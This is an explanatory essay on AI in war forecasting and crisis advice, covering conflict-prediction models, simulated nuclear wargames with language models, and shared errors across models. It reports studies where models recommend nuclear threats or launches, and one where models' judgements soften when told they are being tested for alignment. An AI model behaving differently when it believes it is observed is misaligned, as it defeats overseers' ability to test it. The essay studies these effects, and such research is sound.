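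Mittermaier and colleagues explain why more data on the causes of war have not solved the problem of predicting it. Researchers have found many conditions that make conflict more likely, but no combination that is sufficient for it, and very similar places often turn out differently. Figures on poverty or political institutions change too slowly to show when fighting will start, and some arrive too late to use. That usually leaves past violence as the only detailed and timely predictor, so current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when war will break out. In a 2017 article that Mittermaier and colleagues cite, Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann wrote that machine learning can handle complicated interactions between causes, but warned that data on risk factors vary widely in quality and that geopolitical change can make old patterns invalid.

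*The geometry of conflict* (2026) shows, for example, that the VIEWS forecast map for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023 closely resembled a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. A rival method, ShapeFinder, predicted eight such squares.

Comparisons with simple rules give mixed results. Hegre and colleagues report that in an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse on common measures than a rule that always predicted no change. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* found that combining the entries produced a significantly better forecast than the average single model. In the tests reported in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), VIEWS and a newer model called HydraNet both clearly beat the no-change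 rule on most measures. HydraNet also beat VIEWS on the main measure, although it learns only from where and when past violence occurred, with no political or economic data. That measure rewards a model for ranking the places that do see violence above the rest, which is easier than predicting a change.

The next competition tested forecasts of the real future, from July 2024 to June 2025. In February 2025 PRIO reported interim results in which Conflictology, one of the organisers' own benchmarks, was ahead of every entry for both countries and smaller areas. The models from Mittermaier's team, which had beaten nearly all the benchmarks the team tried in tests on 2018 to 2023, also trailed Conflictology but were among the closest challengers for smaller areas. The team's margins in those earlier tests were tiny, but its simulations suggest that with so many zeros, a tiny difference in score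 can reflect a large difference in quality. Its models also did best in countries that had some violence, where it matters most.

In December 2025 PRIO (2025) published the VIEWS forecast for 2026. Its list of the ten countries with the most expected deaths began with Ukraine, Palestine/Israel and Sudan, and did not include Iran. The war with Iran began two months later. A reader of the list would have had no warning, although this does not prove the forecast was bad, because a top-ten list does not show what probability the model gave to that war. VIEWS had correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. This is useful to an aid agency deciding where to send supplies, but it is less impressive as foresight, because many wars last for years and copying the previous year's list would also get several right.

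Users' experience fits these results. Katayoun Kishi, chief data scientist at ACLED, a non-profit that tracks political violence, told The Economist that its model works well where good data exist. It correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings for July 2023 in the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal factions had already been fighting. Scognamillo's team finds three public models useful, including ACLED's and VIEWS, but only once a conflict is under way. He considers all models unreliable for predicting the start of a new one. Severity is also hard to predict. ScienceBlog's *Why Modern Algorithms Still Struggle to Forecast Conflict* describes work by Niraj Kushwaha and colleagues, who sorted nearly three decades of African conflicts into three types and found that knowing the type was almost no help in predicting how many people would die.

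### Results that were too good

Some published successes have come from mistakes in testing. To test a model fairly, researchers train it on some of the data and test it on the rest. Data leakage happens when information the model would not have in real use gets into the training or the test, making the model look more accurate than it is.

Kapoor and Narayanan searched for studies that predicted civil war and found 12 that tested on held-back data and shared their complete code and data. Four claimed that complex machine-learning models did better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no errors in the other eight. One team filled gaps in the training and test data together, so the test cases influenced the values the model learned from. Two others reused a dataset with gaps filled in this way. The fourth included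 variables that stood in for civil war itself.

Once the errors were corrected, the complex models did no better than the old method in three of the studies. In the fourth, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of these errors was visible in the text of the papers, all of which had appeared in leading journals. A defence ministry that buys a model based on the developer's own tests, and cannot inspect the code, is in a worse position than those journals' readers.

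The old method also does better than guessing, so civil war is still partly predictable. But the scores are uncertain even without leakage. One of the 12 studies had only 11 outbreaks of civil war in its test data, and its model scored 0.85, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.66 to 0.95. Language models bring a further risk of leakage. The invasion of Ukraine, for example, is not a fair forecasting test for a model whose training text includes news from 2022.

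Rhombus Power's best-known success concerns that invasion. Bajak reported that the company used generative AI to predict it four months in advance, with 80 per cent certainty, for an unnamed US government client. This is best treated as a company claim, because the article does not quote the forecast or list any others the company made with the same confidence, and companies have a commercial reason to publicise their successes.

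Even if the claim is true, one success is weak evidence. An invasion with a true probability of 80 per cent is only 1.6 times as likely to happen as one with a true probability of 50 per cent. To check whether events the company rates at 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time, a buyer would need all the forecasts it made at that level. If 16 out of 20 came true, the result would match the forecasts exactly, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would still run from 56 to 94 per cent. The same caution applies to blaming a forecaster for one apparent miss. A new forecasting system from the think-tank RAND gave a 20 per cent chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026, and neither outcome would show by itself whether that number was right.

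### RYaN, a Soviet warning system

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a computer model in the 1970s to warn of an American nuclear attack. The programme was called RYaN or VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. Much of the public information about it comes from a top-secret American review, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The review became public in 2015 with parts blacked out.

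KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, so their model compared the Soviet Union's combined military, economic and political power with that of the United States. The United States had a fixed score of 100. The programme's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 but preferred 70. The database had 40,000 weighted elements. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, reportedly received the results every month.

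By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The Board's sources said that if it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The review also cites a report that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks.

The model had a problem that more data could not fix. Its elements reportedly reflected the factors Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War, a single war fought before two nuclear powers faced each other. The United States had never launched a first strike on the Soviet Union, so nobody could test whether a score of 40 was more dangerous than one of 60. The score also measured relative strength, while the danger depended on what American leaders intended. The Board suspected that a number appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

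From 1981, RYaN was also a worldwide search for evidence. That May, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference that the new American administration was preparing for war, and he made strategic military intelligence the KGB's top priority. A special unit had until November to write instructions for KGB stations abroad. Some officers in the field thought the requirements were badly designed because they were rushed.

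Officers had a long list of indicators to watch. It covered plans to deploy forces and deliver nuclear strikes, the President's airborne headquarters and the airfields it could use, the work of the National Security Council, the movement of money and gold on Wall Street, and even the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings. Many of these things change for ordinary reasons, and the longer such a list is, the more likely it is that some item will look alarming in any given fortnight.

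In February 1983 Moscow ordered stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks whether or not they had anything new. The rule was sensible in principle, because an analyst needs a record of the quiet periods to work out a base rate. But the London station sent alarmist reports on Western military preparations to satisfy Moscow's demands. The Advisory Board found that none of the political officers there who worked on RYaN believed an attack was near, and two of them complained to the head of the station. A reader in Moscow would have seen many reports of danger and no sign of the officers' doubts. If several stations did the same, pooling their reports would have made the danger look better confirmed.

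American deception may have added to the error. The FBI noted that some double agents under US control had passed on material that the Soviets could have read as evidence of plans to attack first.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, its yearly exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise tested new procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness through several stages to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Such an exercise produces many of the signs that would come before a real attack. Moscow asked its stations to report on the alert status of US bases, and Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise did nothing in response. The Board judged that they had acted correctly, but on instinct, because they had no guidance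 on what the Soviet moves might mean.

Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington that fought for 12 years to have the review released, takes the review as proof that the war scare was real. It also quotes critics who call the subject "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis" and complain that writers keep citing one another and the same thin evidence. In early 1984 John McMahon, the acting head of the CIA, wrote that Soviet leaders had used international tension before to mobilise their people. Documents published by the archive also suggest that some leaders were putting on a show of alarm to stop the deployment of American missiles in Europe. The archive's view is that there was both real fear and bluster.

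The model's importance is also unclear. The Board found no evidence that Soviet leaders had tied it to military plans, and could not tell how much it influenced the Politburo's thinking. The review does not trace any particular report from London to a change in the score. There is better evidence that a central demand for signs of attack led officers to send warnings they did not believe. That finding holds whether or not the world was close to nuclear war.

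McNamara's body count distorted reporting in Vietnam in a similar way. Superiors judged units by it, so officers had a reason to inflate it and to count dead civilians as enemy fighters. A model trained on those reports would have learned partly what officers wanted their superiors to believe.

### Experts have the same few cases

A defender of the models can reply that human experts have no more nuclear crises to learn from than the models do, and that they too generalise from a handful of wars, often badly. *Using machine learning to forecast conflict events* cites research in which experts' geopolitical predictions were sometimes no better than random guesses. Eddie Lee, a colleague of Kushwaha, told ScienceBlog that experts have incredible intuition about the conflicts they know well, but that no single expert can follow the tens of thousands of violent events each year.

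The history of surprise attacks supports this reply. Brenner recalls that in 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. In 1973 the head of Israel's military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. American analysts also misread the war scare. In May and August 1984 they told the president they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the evidence had never justified such confidence and the analysts had explained away the facts that did not fit.

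The scarcity of cases is a reason to doubt a confident number from either a general or a model, but not a reason to prefer the general's estimate. Finding out which is more accurate requires direct comparisons of human and AI forecasters. Experts can sometimes add evidence about the case at hand that no dataset contains, such as a conversation with a foreign minister. A model can apply the base rate consistently, which people often fail to do.

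For the 1984 estimates, the Board recommended a method that would work with either source. Analysts should set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it is, and estimate the harm to the country if leaders wrongly rejected it. The estimate of harm matters most when the estimate of likelihood is poor. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought that the Soviets were probably pretending to be afraid. Even a small chance that their fear was real was still a reason to be careful with the next exercise, because if the United States ignored real fear, it could have led to nuclear war.

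## What language models recommend in simulated crises

A language model's recommendation involves judgement as well as prediction. Governments do not publish such advice from real crises, so the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers give a model a role, a situation and usually a list of possible actions. Most of these studies measure escalation, meaning moves that raise the intensity or stakes of a conflict.

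Experts disagree about when a threat is wise, so there is no agreed set of correct answers for scoring recommendations in these simulations. Researchers can still test whether a recommendation stays the same when nothing relevant to the decision has changed. If a model is given the same briefing twice and recommends talks one time and a nuclear threat the other, something other than the briefing caused the difference.

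The first well-known studies date from 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran wargames with five models. All five escalated in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same simulated US-China crisis to 107 national security experts and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For about half of the 21 possible actions, the models chose the action as often as the experts did, but they were more likely to escalate in the first of the game's two moves.

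Those models are long out of date, but the debate that began with them continues. It mixes up three claims: that language models are prone to escalate, that their advice is unstable, and that their advice depends on how the task is framed. People who believe the first claim will look for a model that escalates less, while those who believe the third will look at who wrote the prompt.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

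In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash face each other in simulated crises as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, adapted from the one the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Eight of the actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions and had a value of 0. Protests, sanctions and conventional war had higher values, up to 100, and the nuclear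 actions came after them: signalling at 125, a limited strike at 450, a threat against cities at 850 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. The models saw the descriptions but not the numbers. The side that chose the higher action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other models. It regularly threatened cities but never went further. Gemini was erratic and made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because of accidents that Payne had built into the game. The accidents affected 5 to 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions and moved them up by one to three steps.

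GPT-5.2 changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one. It reached 450 or higher in one of six appearances without a deadline (a game against itself counts as two) and in all eight with one. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one.

Such a large change in escalation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. Payne acknowledges that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario. In one, the models read that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The best evidence that the deadline itself had an effect comes from a scenario about a race for mineral rights, where GPT-5.2 still reached between 450 and 725 even though national survival was not at stake. To isolate the deadline's effect, researchers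 would have to run the same scenario with and without it.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or about 7 per cent. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming, and suggests that training may make capitulation hard to learn or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may be a simpler explanation. A side that chose a milder action than its opponent lost ground, and in the alliance scenario the models were warned that backing down would drive allies away. People trying to win might not have conceded either, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

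A model's aggression score also depends partly on its opponent. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while GPT-5.2 against Claude reached 575 and Claude against Gemini reached 850.

The games also tested how well each model predicted its opponent's next action. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the actual action 66 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. That standard is easy to meet in a conventional war, where a forecast of 50 would count as right for any action on the list, but much harder among the widely spaced nuclear actions. In one of the worst misses, on turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to winning and judged that its opponent's resolve might be weakening, because GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not followed it up. GPT-5.2 then threatened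 Claude's cities and won the game.

### What the 95 per cent counts

The best-known number from the study is 95 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* explained it as at least one tactical nuclear weapon exploding in 20 of 21 matches. Payne's paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, though a signal can be just an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. It gives the same figure for games with "tactical nuclear use", which it defines as an action with a value of 450 or more.

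That second category is wider than its name suggests, because it includes the threat against cities at 850 and a final warning at 950, neither of which involves firing anything. Payne mentions three occasions on which a state made such a threat and it had less effect than it would have had after a nuclear strike. The paper's counts also include accidents, so a nuclear threat that the game raised by one step would be counted as a limited strike. The figure establishes that at least one side reached 450 or higher in 20 games. Fewer games may have included a deliberate nuclear strike, but the result would still be worrying unless the number were far smaller.

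### Choosing from a list

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose from five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the state and the wording, shuffled the options and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across all topics.

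No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Nuclear threats were more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for the Chinese model GLM. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

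Answers to the same question often varied. All five agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. For DeepSeek the figure was 42 per cent, so an officer who consulted it once might have received advice to make a nuclear threat, while a colleague who asked the same question received milder advice.

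Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, a fairly high value. A lower setting would make the answers more alike, but a model that leans only slightly towards restraint could then recommend it nearly every time, and the officer would mistake a near tie for a firm view.

Recommendations also depended on which state the model was advising. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference may reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines, which a good adviser would take into account, rather than bias.

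An earlier benchmark from the same research group at CSIS, a think-tank in Washington, had a different result. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, which covers 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs, found that all the models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China, though they generally preferred cooperation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) notes that the benchmark tested seven models, and that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two benchmarks do not contradict each other, because the earlier one counted escalation of every kind and the later one counted nuclear options in newer models. Neither shows that models in general push the United States towards war.

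The options a test offers can affect the pattern of answers. GLM and Gemini appeared hawkish on arms control, refusing to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time. But when Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. On the escalation questions, they chose it in only 12 of 64 answers. The main test also lacked options a real adviser would want, such as consulting allies or asking for more information, and had no human answers for comparison.

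*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students on American graduate courses, using four of the students' crisis exercises, including one on Taiwan and one on the Arctic. The models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so agreement in the second round was about what random picking would produce. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions as the crises developed, so an increase in severity is not necessarily peculiar to models.

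### The same decision in other words

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed only the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. A launch would eliminate Beta and win the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt told the model that Alpha's leaders expected it to win and did not mention civilians. Each model answered 30 times in each language, in three situations: Alpha was losing badly, level or far ahead.

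When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was far ahead and had no need to launch, Sonnet did so in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing, Sonnet launched in nearly every run, regardless of language. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 per cent of the English runs, 13 per cent of the Japanese runs and all of the French runs when Alpha was ahead. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

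In a follow-up test, instructing Sonnet to write out its analysis in English raised the launch rate in the English version from 40 to 93 per cent. When "Japanese" replaced "English" in that instruction, the rate was 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims and that the model picks up this association, which is plausible but untested. Another Claude model produced the translations, so small differences in wording may have contributed to the main result. They cannot explain the follow-up result, because the rest of the prompt stayed in English.

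The Japanese answers were not clearly the sound ones, because the prompt had given a launch a benefit and no drawback, and the models that launched followed those values. When Sonnet refused in Japanese because there was no reason to pay "the moral cost", it added a value that the prompt had left out. Most leaders would surely want that moral consideration included whatever language a staff officer wrote in.

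*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) examined whether models' willingness to go to war changes when they are told they are being tested. Twenty models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, played a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. Each prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as either low or high, and the models rated their willingness to go to war from 0 to 100. Each model saw all 32 combinations ten times with the opening sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 prompts.

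Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when that sentence was present, and it fell for every model. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answer for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. Adjusted for the generally lower scores, the weight on success fell by about a third and the weight on domestic support by half, while the weight on civilian deaths hardly changed.

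The forecasts were identical in both versions, so the extra sentence changed only the judgement. The reason is less clear. The sentence reveals that the model is being tested, but it also mentions human values, which a model could treat as an instruction to give them more weight. Chupilkin's design cannot separate these explanations, and Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive. Under either explanation, an armed force that tests a model with prompts clearly labelled as safety tests may see calmer answers than its officers will get when they use it.

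Other wording changes have had smaller effects. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear options rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and about four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

### Where the escalation comes from

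In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected escalation but did not see it at first. Their AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute, and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the players also set their own aims, and they carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides ended the crisis without a nuclear demonstration. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

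League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they quote, blame the training data, which contains plenty of writing about coercion and deterrence but relatively little about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell from their games which explanation is right. Their setup also differed from Payne's in allowing free-form moves and setting no goals, and they do not know which difference mattered.

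Touchent's results suggest that neither explanation is enough by itself. All nine models were instructed to win, yet when Alpha was far ahead, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English and GPT-5.2 always did. Since the objective was the same, the difference must come from how the developers built and trained the models. Training also seems the most likely reason the same model, with the same objective, chose differently in Japanese. In the 2024 wargames by Rivera and colleagues, the model that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. But the players in League and Dawson's third game presumably had the same training as those in the first two, so the objective appears to have made the difference there. Escalation probably depends both on how readily a model escalates, which is determined by its training, and on how strongly the task pushes it to do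 so.

If objectives do matter, that should give a military user little reassurance, because staff officers who ask for advice usually have an aim. A government at odds with its neighbour would state an aim like "resolve the dispute on our terms", so League and Dawson's third game is closer to real use than their first.

Elbaum and Panter are more optimistic, because users can also make a model less likely to escalate. They reran the neutral scenario from the 2024 wargames with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, playing all eight countries for 14 simulated days. In one version, they told the model to write private thoughts about how to de-escalate before each move. Over ten runs, this cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and the model took no nuclear actions. Lowering the model's temperature almost to zero cut the score by 48 per cent, and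 telling it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

Elbaum and Panter's experiment shows that an ordinary user can make a model less aggressive in a game. They acknowledge that their score did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the experiment does not show that the advice got better. A country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. An instruction can also have the opposite of its intended effect. When Lamparth and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three presidential priorities, to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, it became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. And if a 50-word instruction can make a model less aggressive, a user who already favours a strike can probably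 write one that does the reverse.

### Escalatory, unstable or framed

This evidence doesn't support a general claim that language models are escalatory, because the same model can behave very differently from one study to the next. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in Touchent's game, chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, and played 40 turns against itself in Payne's alliance scenario without firing a nuclear weapon. A single score for how warlike GPT-5.2 is would therefore mean very little. Some models do escalate more than others within one test, which should matter to a buyer, but the ranking may not hold in another test.

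When Jensen and colleagues repeated the same questions, the models sometimes changed their advice. Gemini gave the same answer all five times on 72 per cent of the escalation prompts, while DeepSeek did so on 25 per cent.

The claim that framing changes what models recommend has the broadest support. Experiments by different researchers, using different designs, found that the language used, a remark about testing and a stated objective each changed the recommendations. The size of the effect depends on the model, and framing can't raise the launch rate much in models that already launch in almost every run.

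A model can answer a repeated question consistently and still be sensitive to how the question is framed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models when Jensen and colleagues repeated a question, but it also reacted more strongly than any other model to Chupilkin's extra sentence, with its willingness to start a war falling from 26.8 to 0.06. An office that asked Gemini the same question five times and got five matching answers could easily conclude that the advice was solid. Repeating the question would reveal instability, but the office would have to reword it to find out how much the framing contributed.

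Human advisers may have the same weaknesses. Neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues put their questions to people, so nobody knows how often a panel of generals would contradict itself over the same 76 scenarios. The results are a reason to doubt that a model's recommendation reflects a settled view of the case, but they do not show that a general's recommendation is more likely to reflect one.

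### From a game to a briefing

In Payne's games, models made the decisions on both sides. A model advising a real government would face a human adversary and report to a person who could reject its advice, and separate experiments are needed to study how people respond to such advice. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) objected that the scenarios were too extreme for the results to carry over to the real world, and that the study did not use the companies' best models. Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and presents the games as a way to study how the models reason.

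The objection is right about frequencies. Payne designed the 21 crises to put the players under pressure, so the share that went nuclear doesn't show how often real ones would. But a game can still reveal a fault that would matter in a briefing. Claude misread its opponent on turn 11, and a model could make the same kind of mistake in an intelligence assessment, whether or not it also controls the weapons.

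Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, similarly argues that open-ended wargames are useful today as stress tests for models that might influence decisions. Passing one does not show that a model is safe to use, and Matlin argues that wargames relying on language models should not inform plans, doctrine or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. The same caution applies to Elbaum and Panter's calmer game and to League and Dawson's first two games.

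Questions with a fixed list of answers are closer to one part of staff work, comparing courses of action, but they leave out most of the rest. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) warn that single questions and multiple choice can be useful for narrow tasks but can mislead when people treat them as a measure of overall diplomatic judgement. Armed forces are adopting the models faster than researchers are testing them for this kind of work. Pozniak and Sania screened nearly 80,000 records of research papers and identified only 12 that evaluated AI for it.

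The results also do not transfer reliably from one model to another. Payne expected newer versions, possibly with different behaviour, to replace the models in the study soon. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, November 2026) describes an informal test in which models decided whether to order a strike that would save 1,000 of their own civilians but kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, did not show this pattern, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed it more weakly. This was one writer's experiment with a single stylised dilemma, but it shows that a finding about one model may not apply even to closely related models.

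The finding that models are sensitive to framing has held up better than any ranking of which models are more hawkish. A list of priorities changed GPT-3.5's answers in 2024, and a single sentence changed the answers of all 20 models in Chupilkin's much newer panel in 2026. Later models may be steadier. But a calm answer from an earlier version is weak evidence of what the version an office uses will recommend, until someone has tested that version with the office's own instructions and documents.

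## Shared error: when many advisers rely on one source

A leader who doubts a piece of advice can ask more people, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose ten offices each assess whether a neighbour is about to attack, and each is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will be wrong together about once in 10 billion cases. If all ten take their answer from one model that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, each office is as accurate as before, but all ten will be wrong together in one case in ten.

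Concentrated errors are mistakes that many offices make at once because they share a model, training data or a source. They can occur even when the average error rate is low. If every office uses the same excellent model, it will seldom be wrong, but when it is, no office will have the right answer. Mediocre analysts who never speak to one another may often be wrong, but rarely all at once.

### How much another adviser adds

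Suppose n advisers estimate the same quantity, such as the number of months before a rival can test a new missile, and the leader takes the average. Let v be the variance of each adviser's error, which is the average squared error if the adviser does not consistently guess too high or too low. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two advisers, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To get the variance of the average, add up n variances of size v and n(n − 1) covariances of size rv, and divide by n squared:

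variance of the average = (nv + n(n − 1)rv) / n² = v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent advisers would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0.2, three advisers count as about 2.1 independent advisers, and ten count as about 3.6. If r is 0.77, three count as about 1.2 and ten as about 1.3. Adding more would help very little, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.3 here.

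The formula assumes that the advisers are equally accurate, and it covers only the part of their error that varies from case to case. If every adviser tends to overestimate by ten months, the average will be ten months too high however many advisers there are.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

An office that wants a second opinion on a model's forecast could ask a model from another company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how independent that second opinion would be. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known by the end of 2025. The error of each forecast was its probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so a forecast of 0.7 for something that did not happen had an error of 0.7.

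The errors of GPT-4o and Claude were correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's errors were correlated at about 0.75 with those of each of the others. The mean correlation was 0.77, so by the formula the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. (Spiro puts the number at about 1.3.) All three also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

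Some of the models may have seen the answers in their training data, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before.

A bigger problem is that this way of measuring error exaggerates how much the models' mistakes overlap. Two perfect forecasters of a coin toss would both say 50 per cent every time. Their errors would match exactly, giving a correlation of 1, although neither had made a mistake. Part of the 0.77 correlation must come from events that nobody could have foreseen. But much of the error was avoidable. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three models. The users could follow the news, however, while the models saw only the question and a background description.

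Spiro also cites earlier research in which the errors of people in a crowd typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3. Those people were not answering these 568 questions, so the comparison is rough.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the coin-toss problem because the right answer already exists when the model responds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

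*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models with the same developer or a similar design tended to agree more. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, although nobody has publicly stated a direct link between the two models. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors on average, but the errors that remain may be more alike.

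Other tests have had similar results. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among them at random, the most popular wrong option would have drawn about 23 per cent of the models. Its actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23 and 100 per cent.

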